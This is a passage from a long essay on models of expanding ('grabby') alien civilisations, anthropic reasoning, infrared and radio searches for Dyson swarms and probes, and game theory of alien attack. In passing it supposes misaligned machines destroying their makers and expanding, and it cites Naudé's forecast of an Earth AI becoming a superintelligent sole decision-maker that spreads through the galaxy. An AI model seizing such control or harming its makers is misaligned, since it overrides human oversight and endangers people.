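*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) keeps the expanding spheres but uses a simpler rule for when they begin. It calls a civilisation grabby if it expands fast, lasts, visibly changes the region it controls and prevents civilisations like ours from arising there. The model's three parameters are a power n, a rate constant and an expansion speed.

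The power comes from a theory that the physicist Brandon Carter introduced in 1983. It assumes that the path from lifeless matter to advanced life includes several hard steps, each of which would usually take much longer than a planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n hard steps within the planet's habitable lifetime, T_h, is proportional to T_h to the power n. With six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance.

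On the few planets that complete every hard step, the steps tend to be evenly spaced, even if some are much harder than others, because each had to happen unusually early for all of them to fit. The gaps between steps and the time left after the last one all average T_h/(n + 1). Hanson and colleagues estimate the Earth's window, T_h, at about 5.4 billion years. Life appeared after about 0.4 billion years, which suggests 12.5 hard steps, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests 3.9. They use 6 as their middle estimate of n and 3 to 12 as the plausible range. Two gaps are not much data, but both are consistent with six steps, which would give an average gap of 0.77 billion years.

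The rate constant determines how soon grabby civilisations appear in a given volume. Hanson and colleagues estimate it from today's date. They assume that humanity has some chance of becoming grabby within about 10 million years, and that our place and time are not special. They can then treat today's date as a random draw from the dates at which grabby civilisations begin, even if humanity never expands.

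Hanson and colleagues use the absence of visible grabby civilisations to infer that they expand at more than half the speed of light. In their simulations, grabby civilisations already fill a third to a half of space by the average date when one begins, and their visible regions typically look much larger than the full moon. Our failure to see any such region fits very badly with expansion speeds below about a third of the speed of light.

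Robin Hanson and his colleagues estimate that expanding, or "grabby", civilisations now control 40 to 50 percent of space, and that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. They estimate that about one galaxy in a million produces a grabby civilisation. Because most galaxies are small, they count the Milky Way as a thousand average ones, which makes the rate about one per thousand galaxies like ours. If they are right, machines that reached the Earth would almost certainly come from another galaxy.

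Humanity's descendants would meet a grabby civilisation in about 200 million to 2 billion years. Durham University's *Scientists’ model suggests alien encounters are on the horizon* (2021) sums this up as "roughly a billion years". Two scenarios give an idea of the spread:

| | 0.5c, n = 6 | 0.75c, n = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of origin dates, in billions of years after the Big Bang | 15.3 to 21.2 | 13.5 to 16.0 |
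| Middle half of times from origin to first meeting, in billions of years | 0.49 to 2.2 | 0.19 to 0.88 |
| Earliest 1 percent meet another within | 19 million years | 6 million years |

If grabby civilisations expand at 0.5c, at least three-quarters of them can already see another one when they begin. We see none, which would put us in the minority. This favours higher speeds but doesn't rule out 0.5c.

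The bottom row also gives a rough chance of an arrival soon. If 1 percent of civilisations meet another within 19 million years, and the chance builds up evenly over that time, the chance of a meeting in the next 1,000 years is about one in 2 million, or about one in 600,000 in the faster scenario. Both estimates are probably too high if humanity stays at home, because the times include our own expansion towards the other civilisation. Both are close to the figure Turchin and Denkenberger reached with a much simpler example.

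### A deadline for new life

Biological intelligence that has not arisen in a region before an expanding civilisation arrives may never have the chance to. The smallest stars can shine for some 20 trillion years. Hanson and colleagues calculate that, without expanders, more than 99 percent of advanced life would arise after today, unless there are fewer than three hard steps and planets stay habitable for less than 50 billion years. Yet in the slower scenario, three-quarters of grabby civilisations have begun by about 7 billion years from now, and little empty space is left for anyone else. If this is right, expansion would prevent nearly all the advanced life that could otherwise have existed.

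The calculation does not strictly require expanders to stop new civilisations from arising in their territory. Hanson and colleagues allow that some might arise inside a grabby region, but leave them out of the model because they would be able to see that they were in one. An expander that left living planets alone would fit the evidence just as well, provided that its presence was obvious to whoever evolved on them.

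If only one civilisation in R becomes grabby, then once all of space is full, the average grabby region includes the birthplaces of about R others. Far fewer would still exist to be harmed when the expansion front arrived. If they last a million years on average and the nearest front is a billion years away, only about one in a thousand would still be there. Arrival would then be a danger mainly to simple life and to civilisations that last a very long time.

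R also affects how many neighbours we should expect. In the middle estimate, with n = 6, R has to exceed 10,000 before we should expect one other civilisation ever to have existed in our galaxy. If each civilisation lasts a million years, R has to exceed 10 million before we should expect one to be active now. (These figures assume fronts moving at the speed of light. At half that speed, they are four to eight times lower.) So anyone who thinks humanity has a good chance of spreading to the stars, and that others had a similar chance, should expect the Milky Way to be empty of other civilisations.

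### Whether humans are early

The main argument for grabby civilisations is that they explain why humans have appeared so early. About 95 percent of stars last longer than the Sun. Under the power law with six hard steps, a planet that stays habitable 100 times as long as the Earth has a trillion times the chance of producing advanced life. If the planets of long-lived stars stay habitable throughout, nearly all civilisations should arise in the distant future, and humans would be among the very first. But if expanders will soon fill space, later civilisations never arise, and our early date is no longer surprising.

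Olson found no such puzzle. Without any expanders, the average arrival date in his main model is 14.9 billion years after the Big Bang, with a standard deviation of 5.3 billion. Humans are then only about 0.2 standard deviations early, which he calls "completely unsurprising". They are close to average because he assumes that intelligent life arises only on planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old, which leaves out the long future of small stars. Very few expanders are then needed to make humans exactly average, which is why only 3 percent of space is full in the top row of his table.

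The disagreement is therefore largely about small, long-lived stars. Their planets may be poor places for advanced life, because many keep one side permanently turned to the star, suffer violent flares or lose their atmospheres. Hanson and colleagues reply that these objections assume life must follow a path like the Earth's, and that most of them seem irrelevant to planets covered by ocean. They also find that favouring larger stars does not remove the puzzle unless small stars are almost completely excluded. Even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, humans still rank within the earliest 10.6 percent when n is 6.

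Ten percent is not very surprising, though, and the amount of life on a planet matters as well as the planet's lifetime. A planet with a tenth as much life has a tenth as many chances per year to take each hard step. If it also lasts ten times as long, the two effects cancel, whatever the number of steps. Small stars are dim, so their planets may well support less life. Nobody knows whether this is enough to remove the puzzle. If it is, grabby civilisations may still exist, but we would lose the main reason for believing in them.

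### Reasoning from our own existence

All these estimates have to correct for a selection effect, since nobody like us could exist in a place that expanders had already filled. Philosophers disagree about how to do this. Under the self-sampling assumption, we reason as if we were a random member of some group of observers who actually exist, such as all human-stage civilisations. Under the self-indication assumption, we reason as if we were drawn from all possible observers, which favours theories that predict more observers in our situation.

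Suppose two theories are equally plausible, but one predicts a single civilisation like ours and the other predicts a thousand. Under the self-indication assumption, the second theory is 1,000 times as likely as the first. Under the self-sampling assumption, applied to human-stage civilisations, the two remain equally likely. Critics of self-indication object that merely existing shouldn't make anyone so certain of a crowded universe. A drawback of self-sampling is that the answer depends on which group we choose to count ourselves in.

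Olson's 81 scenarios and Hanson's use of our date both rely on self-sampling. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, repeated the exercise with self-indication. He initially gave equal weight to every order of magnitude of the appearance rate. Self-indication favours high rates because they imply more civilisations like ours, but too high a rate leaves no empty galaxies for them to arise in. He found that the chance of at least one expander being visible in principle is 1 − (v/c)³, where v is the expansion speed and c is the speed of light. His formula also implies that the share of space already full is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 100 percent, so it averages 50 percent at any expansion speed. This average is close to Hanson's 40 to 50 percent, but it doesn't depend on humans being early.

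*Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates* (Olson and Ord, 2021) shows that the self-indication assumption also favours slow expansion. It divides the probability of each possible front speed v by v³, because slower fronts leave more room for civilisations like ours. Someone who gave equal odds to top speeds of 0.1c and 0.9c should become 99.9 percent confident in the slower one. Olson and Ord treat this as a prediction. If engineers find that much faster probes are practical, that would count heavily against the self-indication assumption.

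But slow expanders should also be visible, and we have not seen any. If a search that would detect a share s of the expanders whose light has reached us finds none, the divisor becomes v³ + s(1 − v³), where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. In the same example, confidence in the slower speed is then 98.5 percent if s is 1 percent, 88 percent if s is 10 percent, and the original 50 percent if the search is perfect.

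Olson and Ord reach a more troubling result about q, the chance that a human-stage civilisation goes on to expand. Under the self-indication assumption, the probability of each value of q is divided by q, and observing an empty sky does not reverse this. If we began with even odds between q = 1/2 and q = 1/200, we should end up 99 percent sure that q is 1/200. They split q into the chances of clearing separate hurdles, one of which is surviving long enough to expand, and find that each chance becomes lower. They conclude that the risk of human extinction is higher than we would otherwise think.

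This doesn't apply to every kind of extinction. If misaligned machines destroyed their makers and then filled the surrounding galaxies, the civilisation would still have led to an expansion, so it would count towards q. The argument therefore makes both galaxy-wide displacement and expansion by humans less likely. It raises only the risk of extinction without expansion, which could result from a war, a pandemic, or machines that destroy their makers and then stay at home or fail.

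Stuart Armstrong has proposed avoiding the choice between the assumptions by asking what we should do instead of what we should believe. Lukas Finnveden applied this approach to alien civilisations in 2019. Under this approach, someone who cares about total well-being acts much as if they accepted the self-indication assumption, while someone who cares about average well-being acts more as if they accepted the self-sampling assumption. This doesn't tell us how many expanding civilisations there are, but it suggests that people with different values may reasonably plan for different numbers of them.

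### Expansion that nobody can see

The arguments so far about speed assume that filled regions look different from empty ones. Hanson and colleagues consider that the difference may be too subtle for us to have noticed. We could then infer nothing about speed from the empty sky, and slower fronts would be possible. They suggest that astronomers could look for the boundaries of filled regions, which should form long circular arcs across the sky.

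They still assume that we would know if we were inside such a region. Olson assumes this too, and sets aside the possibility of a filled region that its inhabitants cannot detect. The philosopher Magnus Vinding has objected that dividing aliens into the loud, who expand, and the quiet, who mostly do not, leaves out aliens who expand quietly and could already be living around us.

Quiet expansion would undermine the estimates. The appearance rate could be far higher than either model allows, because our existence in an apparently empty galaxy would no longer show that nobody had arrived. The warning time would be zero. If the expanders left living worlds alone, as they would have to have done with the Earth so far, new civilisations could keep arising. There would then be no deadline for new life, and the expanders could not explain why humans are early. If they quietly stopped most rivals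 but had not yet acted against us, the deadline would remain, but we would need to explain our good luck.

The population models can't be used to estimate how likely any of this is. If quiet expanders used little energy and material, they would also affect biological intelligence less than grabby ones. A region full of small, low-power machines would still have most of its planets and starlight unused, so the danger from quiet expanders would be a deliberate attack.

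### Perhaps nobody else is there

There may also be no expanding civilisations. *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* argues that we expect other civilisations to exist because we treat very uncertain quantities as if we knew them. Estimates of the number of civilisations usually multiply single best guesses for a series of factors, such as the fraction of planets on which life begins. When Sandberg, Drexler and Ord account for the uncertainty in these factors, they find it quite possible that we are alone, perhaps even in the observable universe.

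Suppose that the expected number of other civilisations in our galaxy is equally likely to have any order of magnitude between 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁴. Ten of these fourteen orders of magnitude are below one, so there is a 71 percent chance that the expected number is below one. Yet its average is about 310, because a few possibilities in which civilisations are very common pull the average up.

An empty sky is then no paradox, and explaining it doesn't require other civilisations to hide or destroy themselves. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord also conclude that the Fermi paradox gives no grounds for pessimism about human survival. Ord also co-wrote the more pessimistic work with Olson. The conclusions differ mainly because the pessimistic result depends on self-indication, which gives extra weight to universes with many civilisations like ours. Without that weighting, the crowded possibilities in the example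 remain a minority.

If we are alone, no machines are on their way here, and no other civilisation is in danger from ours. But an expansion from Earth would then face no rivals. Machines that displaced humanity could spread through every galaxy within reach, and whether new biological intelligence arose there would depend on what the machines did.

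## Sky surveys and searches for probes

The population models assume that the sky shows no signs of alien technology, so they are only as reliable as the searches that found none. Most of these searches look for waste heat because, as Dyson pointed out, any large user of energy must give it off. A galaxy whose stars were surrounded by Dyson swarms would therefore be dim in visible light and bright in the infrared.

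In 2014 the astronomer Jason Wright and his colleagues wrote this down as an energy balance,

α + ε = γ + ν′,

in which every term is a fraction of the galaxy's starlight. The covering fraction, α, is the share of starlight that the swarms intercept, and ε is any energy they get from other sources, such as black holes. On the other side, γ is the energy that leaves as waste heat and ν′ is the energy that leaves in other forms, such as radio beams. Most searches assume that ε and ν′ are zero, so that α = γ.

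The waste-heat temperature is the temperature of the surfaces that radiate the heat. The heat is brightest at a wavelength of about 2,900 micrometres divided by this temperature in kelvin. A swarm at 300 kelvin is brightest at about 10 micrometres and one at 100 kelvin at about 29, both much longer than the wavelength of visible light, which is around half a micrometre.

One swarm might go undetected by sending its heat away from us, but swarms around billions of stars are unlikely to all do so. A swarm built by machines would give off the same heat as one built by living things, so these surveys can't show which kind of builder made it.

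### Telling a swarm from dust

Interstellar dust also absorbs starlight and glows in the infrared. In a spiral galaxy like ours, it reprocesses roughly a third of the starlight, so extra infrared light alone is weak evidence of a civilization. *The G Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Curtis, Rowland and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways to distinguish a civilization's infrared glow from that of dust.

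The cheapest test for telling swarms from dust compares the red and blue-green light from glowing hydrogen. Without dust, the red is 2.86 times as bright as the blue-green. Dust blocks more of the blue-green, so the ratio of red to blue-green is higher in a dusty galaxy. Swarms block starlight before it reaches the gas, which dims both colours equally and leaves the ratio unchanged. A galaxy with a lot of infrared light but a ratio near 2.86 would be hard to explain with dust. In tests on model galaxies, swarms that took half the starlight raised the infrared excess between 8 and 30 micrometres about eightfold in a typical galaxy and about a hundredfold in the least dusty.

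Dust also leaves bumps and dips in the spectrum, for example from silicate grains near 10 and 18 micrometres, while a swarm's spectrum should be smooth. In spiral galaxies, warm dust collects along the arms where stars are forming, but the heat of a galaxy-wide civilisation should follow the overall distribution of stars. Active nuclei are the hardest to rule out. In these, a central black hole swallows gas and heats the surrounding dust, which can have an almost featureless spectrum, much like a swarm's.

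### Searches from 1999 to 2016

In the first search, in 1999, James Annis looked for galaxies that were too faint for their mass. The motions of a galaxy's stars reveal its mass, which normally predicts its brightness. Swarms would hide the light but not the mass. Annis checked 137 galaxies and found none missing three-quarters or more of its light.

Wright's group then started G-HAT (Glimpsing Heat from Alien Technologies), which used data from WISE, a NASA satellite that mapped the whole sky in four infrared bands. Roger Griffith and colleagues reported on about 100,000 galaxies in 2015. None was reprocessing more than 85 percent of its starlight, and only about 50 were bright enough in the infrared to be reprocessing more than half. These included well-known dusty galaxies such as Arp 220. The search could not test for much smaller fractions because ordinary dusty galaxies and active nuclei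 have the same infrared colours as swarms.

Michael Garrett checked 93 of the G-HAT candidates against radio data. In galaxies that form many stars, infrared and radio brightness rise together, but waste heat would add only to the infrared. Most of the 93 fitted this pattern. Nine had unusually little radio emission for their infrared brightness, and he found ordinary explanations for at least three of them.

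In 2016 the astronomer Brian Lacki looked for the most extreme case, a galaxy completely enclosed by material only slightly warmer than the background radiation of space, at about 3 kelvin. He searched a catalogue of sources from the Planck satellite, which mapped that background. According to Curtis and colleagues, the search covered roughly three million galaxies and found no source with the right spectrum. Lacki concluded that Type III civilisations, which command the power of a whole galaxy, effectively do not exist in the observable universe. The search did not test for galaxies that are only partly covered, or for swarms at ordinary temperatures.

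### The rule of three

A survey that finds no swarms still sets an upper limit on the fraction of galaxies that host them. Suppose this fraction is f, and the survey would detect a swarm in any of the N galaxies it examines. The chance that it finds none is (1 − f)^N, which is close to e^(−fN) when f is small. This chance falls to 5 percent when fN = ln 20, or about 3, so the upper limit on f at 95 percent confidence is about 3/N.

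For N = 10,000, the limit is 0.0003, or one galaxy in about 3,300. If the observable universe has 100 billion galaxies, up to 30 million could be hosts. For Lacki's three million galaxies, the limit is one in a million. If a survey would detect only half the swarms in its sample, N has to be halved, which doubles the limit.

### The WISE limits of January 2026

In *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026) used WISE data to set an upper limit on the waste heat from swarms in each of 19,617 nearby galaxies. They took each galaxy's light at 12 and 22 micrometres, added three times the measurement error, and calculated how much waste heat there could be if all of it came from swarms. Because they did not try to separate swarms from dust, the true amount could be anywhere from zero to that limit. At 300 kelvin, the median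 limit is 540 million times the Sun's output, or about 1.8 percent of the starlight of a galaxy like the Milky Way. It is 1.7 percent at 150 kelvin and 2.9 percent at 600.

They then use the rule of three to argue that no more than 0.016 percent of nearby galaxies can be turning 21 percent or more of a Milky Way's starlight into 300-kelvin heat. This doesn't follow from their data. For N they count only galaxies whose cap is below the 21 percent threshold, but a galaxy that gave off that much waste heat would have a cap above it, so N would exclude every host, however common hosts were.

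The table of caps better shows what the data allow. At 300 kelvin, 5 percent of the galaxies have caps above 21 percent of the Milky Way's starlight, and 1 percent have caps above 44 percent. Nearly all of these galaxies are probably just dusty, but this method can't show that. It therefore supports a limit of about 5 percent of the sample, some 300 times weaker than the published limit.

Huang and colleagues also give a limit of one galaxy in 6,500, which uses the whole sample and so avoids this problem. However, it applies only to waste heat above 1.6 times the total starlight of the Milky Way, the loosest cap in the sample.

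Curtis and colleagues also object that the percentages come from dividing the caps by one standard luminosity instead of each galaxy's own. They add that the sample leaves out galaxies with the colours of active nuclei or intense star formation, which a real host might have. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that their limits hardly change when they put those galaxies back. This isn't much reassurance, because they recalculate the limits in the same way.

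### The 129 galaxies of August 2026

The fifth G-HAT paper, by Curtis and colleagues, covers far fewer galaxies in much more detail. They used measurements of 129 nearby galaxies in up to 24 bands, from the ultraviolet to 24 micrometres. They fitted each galaxy twice, first with a model of its stars, gas, dust and black hole, and then with the same model plus swarms around the stars. The ultraviolet and visible light indicate how much dust there should be and how strongly the stars heat it, so the model can predict the infrared light and any excess can be detected. They counted a detection only if adding the swarms improved the fit clearly more than adding any two parameters would be expected to.

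To test their search's sensitivity, Curtis and colleagues added artificial 300-kelvin swarms to the data and ran the same search. In elliptical galaxies, which have little dust, they detected half of the swarms with covering fractions of 4 to 5 percent. In star-forming spirals, the covering fraction had to be about 20 percent for them to detect half. They found no swarms in the real data, and the model without swarms scored better for every galaxy. The closest case was Mrk 273, a very dusty pair of merging galaxies.

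Testing the search on artificial swarms in all 129 galaxies gave a sound value for N. The search recovered 112 of the swarms that covered 25 percent of the starlight, so at most 2.6 percent of similar galaxies can host such swarms. It recovered only 19 of those that covered 5 percent, so the limit for these fainter swarms is 14.6 percent. Both limits are much weaker than the headline limits from January but better supported.

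The limits for individual galaxies vary widely. The median upper limit on the covering fraction is 0.3 percent among the 29 elliptical and similar galaxies without a dominant active nucleus, but 50 to 70 percent for galaxies with dusty active nuclei. In one of the latter, M77, the model with swarms attributes 18 percent of the starlight to swarms despite the galaxy's known active nucleus. When Curtis and colleagues cut out the centre, the figure fell to 10 percent, with an uncertainty that includes zero.

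Astronomers who have never considered swarms could also have listed a host galaxy as something ordinary. When Curtis and colleagues fitted the model without swarms to galaxies with artificial swarms, the fits accounted for the heat with an active nucleus or with recent star formation, overestimating star formation by a factor of up to 40 in massive ellipticals. The team plans to search about 10 million galaxies with archival data for hosts that may have been misclassified this way. But most of those galaxies have measurements in fewer bands, which would raise the detection threshold for ellipticals to about 15 percent.

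| Search | Galaxies | What it could detect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annis, 1999 | 137 | At least 75% of starlight missing | None |
| Griffith and colleagues, 2015 | About 100,000 | Covering fractions above roughly 50–85% | None above 85%, about 50 possible above 50% |
| Lacki, 2016 | About 3 million | Complete cloaks at about 3 kelvin | None |
| Huang and colleagues, 2026 | 19,617 | Nothing directly, since it only sets caps | Median cap 1.8% at 300 kelvin |
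| Curtis and colleagues, 2026 | 129 | 4–5% in ellipticals, about 20% in spirals | None |

The rule of three also assumes that each galaxy is an independent trial, which is reasonable if civilisations stay in their own galaxies but not if they spread between them. Half of the galaxies in the January sample are within about 280 million light-years of us. Hanson and colleagues expect a single grabby civilisation to end up with at least 100,000 galaxies, so the whole sample could fit inside one such region. In that case, finding all 19,617 galaxies empty would be closer to one observation than to 19,617. The surveys are therefore much better evidence about civilisations that fill one galaxy and stop than about those that spread to others.

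### Radio searches

A civilisation could also reveal itself by radio. *An Extragalactic Widefield Search for Technosignatures with the Murchison Widefield Array* (Tremblay and Tingay, 2024) reports a search of 2,880 known galaxies in one large patch of sky, using a radio telescope in Western Australia. Tremblay and Tingay combined 17 hours of data at 98 to 128 megahertz and found no narrowband signal at least six times stronger than the noise. For the 1,317 galaxies with known redshifts, which indicate distance, they also calculated how powerful a transmitter would have to be for them to detect it.

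They describe their limits as on the order of 10²² watts, but this figure applies only to the nearest galaxies. The average limit is 4.4 × 10²⁷ watts, more than 11 times the Sun's output, for a transmitter that broadcasts equally in all directions. A beam aimed at us would need much less power.

Even the figure for the nearest galaxies is doubtful. Tremblay and Tingay calculate distances from redshifts, which is unreliable for nearby galaxies because their random motions also affect redshift. Eight of the 15 nearest galaxies in their table have negative distances. The text gives the smallest distance as 24 million parsecs, but the table starts at 1.3 million. If the text is right, the best limit is about 2.5 × 10²⁵ watts.

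A Type III civilisation that put one part in 10 billion of its power into a single channel in this range would still exceed these limits. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (Lacki, 2025) sets a stronger limit by combining the absence of artificial signals from galaxies that happened to lie behind the targets of earlier searches with counts of radio sources at each brightness. If many galaxies were full of transmitters, they would add a group of bright sources to these counts, even if nobody could pick out any single broadcast. Lacki concludes that fewer than about one large galaxy in a million has a Type III population of radio broadcasters.

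That calculation assumes no significant migration between galaxies, so it has the same weakness as the waste-heat limits if civilisations do spread from one galaxy to another. A more basic problem is that civilisations don't have to broadcast. Any civilisation that uses a lot of energy must give off waste heat, but machines could fill a galaxy and communicate by narrow laser beams that never point at us.

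### One star at a time

Within the Milky Way, astronomers can look for swarms around individual stars. Searches with two earlier infrared satellites, IRAS and ISO, found no confirmed swarms. Project Hephaistos, led from Uppsala University in Sweden, combined WISE data with measurements from the Gaia satellite, which has mapped the positions and distances of more than a billion stars. In 2022 Matías Suazo and colleagues concluded that, of about 270,000 stars within about 330 light-years, fewer than one in 50,000 could have a 300-kelvin swarm that blocks 90 percent of the star's light. The limits are weaker for less complete swarms and for more distant stars.

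In 2024 the same project searched about five million stars and reported seven candidates, all of them red dwarfs, the smallest and dimmest kind of star. Red dwarfs rarely have warm dust around them, so the extra infrared light was hard to explain. Tongtian Ren, Garrett and Andrew Siemion then found radio sources close to three of the seven. They suggested that distant, dusty galaxies with active nuclei lay almost directly behind the stars, and that WISE had blended the light of the two. In 2025 they published sharper radio images of one source, known as candidate G, which showed that it was an active nucleus.

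The other four candidates had no such radio source. But many dusty galaxies are faint in radio, and a few of the five million stars should line up with such galaxies by chance, so background galaxies probably explain these candidates too.

A partly built swarm passing in front of a star might also block some of its light. The best-known candidate is Tabby's star, about 1,470 light-years away, which dims irregularly by up to 20 percent. Ellery still lists the cause as unknown, but observations published in 2018 showed that the dips were deeper in blue light than in red, which fine dust would cause but solid structures would not.

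### Probes in the Solar System

Searches for distant swarms can't rule out a few machines in the Solar System. In the early 1980s, Robert Freitas and Francisco Valdes searched by telescope for probes at points near the Moon's orbit where an object could stay using little fuel, and found none. In 2012, Jacob Haqq-Misra and Ravi Kopparapu argued that searches of the Solar System had been so incomplete that probes between one and ten metres across could easily have gone unnoticed.

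The Moon is the best-photographed place to search for probes. NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has taken pictures of it at about half a metre per pixel, so a five-metre machine would be about ten pixels across. Paul Davies and Robert Wagner proposed in 2013 that volunteers or software search these pictures for artefacts, because scientists had examined only a small share of them closely. Such a search would miss anything buried or smaller than a metre.

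Asteroids are much harder to search. A dark object ten metres across in the main asteroid belt would be about 700 times too faint to appear in a single exposure by the Rubin Observatory in Chile, one of the most powerful survey telescopes. The James Webb Space Telescope has found asteroids about that small, but only in a tiny patch of sky and only as points of light. Spacecraft have photographed about 20 asteroids up close, but more than a million are at least a kilometre wide. None of these searches could detect Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram replicator.

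Ellery doubts that asteroid mining by a self-replicating probe would be recognisable. A machine that has to make all its own parts would waste as little as possible, and its by-products would resemble natural minerals. For example, treating certain rocks with acid produces the same clays that water does. A large deposit of calcium chloride would look suspicious, but the machines could recycle it to recover the acid. Porcelain insulators and abandoned machinery would be unmistakable, though a probe able to repair itself would probably reuse its old equipment. Digging might leave scars, but these might be hard to recognise on the many asteroids that are already loose piles of rubble.

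He thinks the Moon is a more promising place to look. A probe might build its factory there because the Moon's gravity makes materials easier to handle, and power it with nuclear reactors made from lunar rock. He proposes looking for unusual ratios of thorium-232 to neodymium-144 or barium-137. Splitting uranium produces atoms that decay into neodymium-144 and barium-137 within centuries. Reactors also make uranium-236, which decays into thorium-232 over tens of millions of years. This evidence could last for billions of years.

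All three substances also occur naturally, so researchers would have to show that the ratios differed from those in ordinary lunar rock. They would also need a sample from near the reactor. Missions have brought back less than 400 kilograms of lunar material from 11 sites.

Ellery also suggests, more speculatively, that a probe might have left a gift in exchange for the resources it took, buried on the Moon where only a species with advanced technology could find it. The gift might be a universal constructor, a machine that can build almost anything, including copies of itself. Switching it on could therefore risk runaway replication.

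These gaps weaken Hart's Fact A, the starting point of his argument that extraterrestrial civilisations do not exist. We can be fairly confident that no large population of machines is operating in the Solar System, since we would expect to notice missing asteroids or a great deal of waste heat. But we can't rule out that a probe has visited in the past or is here now.

### Swarms without upkeep

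A search can find a swarm only if the swarm lasts long enough to be seen. In *Ground to Dust* (2025), Brian Lacki calculates that after a swarm's guidance systems fail, its collectors drift onto crossing orbits and start to collide. The average time before a collector is hit is roughly its orbital period divided by the fraction of the sky around the star that the swarm covers. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, where one orbit takes a year, this is about ten years for a swarm that covers 10 percent. Each collision produces fragments that cause more collisions, so most of the swarm would soon be rubble and dust.

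The builders of a swarm could delay collisions by arranging the orbits so that they don't cross. But the gravity of planets or companion stars would disturb the arrangement, in some cases within a few million years, and so would pressure from starlight. Lacki concludes that most swarms would be short-lived by cosmic standards unless someone maintained them.

If he is right, a long-lived swarm would be evidence of active operators and not just of a civilisation that died long ago. Machines could maintain a swarm after their makers were gone, so swarms built by machines might last longer and be easier to find. However, an old swarm would not prove that its operators were machines, since a long-lived biological civilisation could maintain one too.

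Short lifetimes also make past expansions harder to rule out. Suppose that every galaxy has had swarms around all its stars for a single period of a million years in the last 10 billion. At any moment, about one galaxy in 10,000 would have them. A perfect survey of 10,000 galaxies would find one host on average, and would have a 37 percent chance of finding none.

Thin swarms would last much longer. If the collectors covered only a millionth of the sky around the star, the average time before a collision would be about a million years. The swarms that are easiest to see would therefore break up soonest.

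### Expansion that surveys would miss

The searches so far are mainly evidence against civilisations that capture a large share of a galaxy's starlight, do so for a very long time, and radiate the heat at temperatures our telescopes can detect. A galaxy full of machines might not meet all three conditions.

An expanding machine civilisation could escape detection by using less energy. Machines that took a millionth of the light of every star would be at least 40,000 times below the lowest detection threshold that Curtis and colleagues reached, but would still be far more powerful than humanity. Curtis and colleagues also imagine an astronomer in the Large Magellanic Cloud, a small neighbouring galaxy, using their method to look at us. The astronomer could be confident of detecting humanity only after we had covered the equivalent of every star within about 16 to 33 light-years.

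Machines could also take all the light from some stars and none from others. In 2019 Lacki pointed out that a galaxy's brightest stars produce most of its light, while small stars are far more numerous and last far longer. A civilisation that wanted a steady supply of energy might therefore prefer the small ones. It could cover most of a galaxy's stars while dimming the galaxy only slightly.

Cold swarms are another gap, because the limits from Curtis and colleagues apply only above 100 kelvin. Below about 25 kelvin, a swarm's heat falls outside all the bands they used. Lacki's Planck search covers complete cloaks near 3 kelvin, so partial swarms between these temperatures remain largely untested. Hiding this way takes a lot of material, though, since a swarm at 100 kelvin needs 81 times the area of one at 300 kelvin to radiate the same power.

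The ships themselves would be hard to spot. Ellery summarises Robert Zubrin's estimates of how far away telescopes could detect different starship engines. Telescopes might detect the light of an antimatter engine from about 100 light-years away, the radio waves from a magnetic brake from about 1,000, and the X-rays from a fusion engine from only about one. These signals would appear only while a ship was speeding up or slowing down, and most of the galaxy is much more than 1,000 light-years away.

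Surveys show distant galaxies as they were when their light left. For half of the galaxies in the January 2026 sample, that was before the first dinosaurs. Machines whose probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light would have had more than enough time since then to fill any of these galaxies.

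## Game theory: whether expanding machines would attack

The sky could look empty because civilisations hide from one another, or because something destroys them soon after they become noticeable. Both explanations assume that at least some civilisations attack others they discover. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can show when an attack would make sense for a machine intelligence whose goal is to survive, but not what goals machines would have.

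### Hunters and hiders

In the berserker hypothesis, named after Saberhagen's stories, a civilisation builds self-replicating probes to seek out and destroy other civilisations. David Brin discussed such "deadly probes" in his 1983 article *The Great Silence*. *The Physics of Intergalactic Force Projection* (2026), which summarises Brin's idea, suggests that one xenophobic civilisation in 10,000 could be enough to sterilise the galaxy. At that rate, the chance of at least one such civilisation arising would be 63 percent in a galaxy that had produced 10,000 civilisations and 1 percent in one that had produced 100.

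The dark forest hypothesis takes its name from a 2008 novel by Liu Cixin, which compares the universe to a forest where every civilisation is a hunter, ready to shoot any other it finds. It assumes that no civilisation can be sure of another's intentions across interstellar distances, and that a weak civilisation may suddenly leap ahead in technology, so even a harmless neighbour could become dangerous. Each civilisation therefore keeps quiet and strikes any other that reveals itself. Keeping quiet might protect us from such civilisations, but not from berserkers that visit every star.

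*Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox* (2025) adds that civilisations travelling close to the speed of light would have a strong motive for either strategy. Time passes more slowly for them, so rivals elsewhere seem to develop quickly. At 0.99c, seven years pass outside for every year on board.

Machines could also destroy living worlds without hostility. *“First in, last out” solution to the Fermi Paradox* (2018) compares this to a construction crew destroying an anthill. The games below concern deliberate attacks.

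### Naudé's two games

The economist Naudé (2023), in *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, applies the dark forest hypothesis to machines. He expects AI on Earth to improve itself into a superintelligence, become the world's single highest decision-maker, and eventually spread through the galaxy. If Earth is typical, the same has happened elsewhere, perhaps hundreds of millions of years ago. Any advanced civilisation we meet is therefore likely to be a machine.

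He then uses two games, based on earlier work by Yasser, to argue that such a machine would destroy us. In the first, Earth decides whether to broadcast, unaware of a civilisation at Proxima Centauri, the nearest star to the Sun. In the second, the aliens have already found Earth and move first.

| Game | What happens | Earth gets | The aliens get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcasting | Earth stays silent | 0 | 0 |
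| Broadcasting | Earth broadcasts, the aliens reply or stay silent | 0 | 0 |
| Broadcasting | Earth broadcasts, the aliens strike | Destruction | A gain |
| Detection | The aliens strike | Destruction | A gain |
| Detection | The aliens do nothing, Earth strikes | A gain | Destruction |
| Detection | Neither strikes | 0 | 0 |

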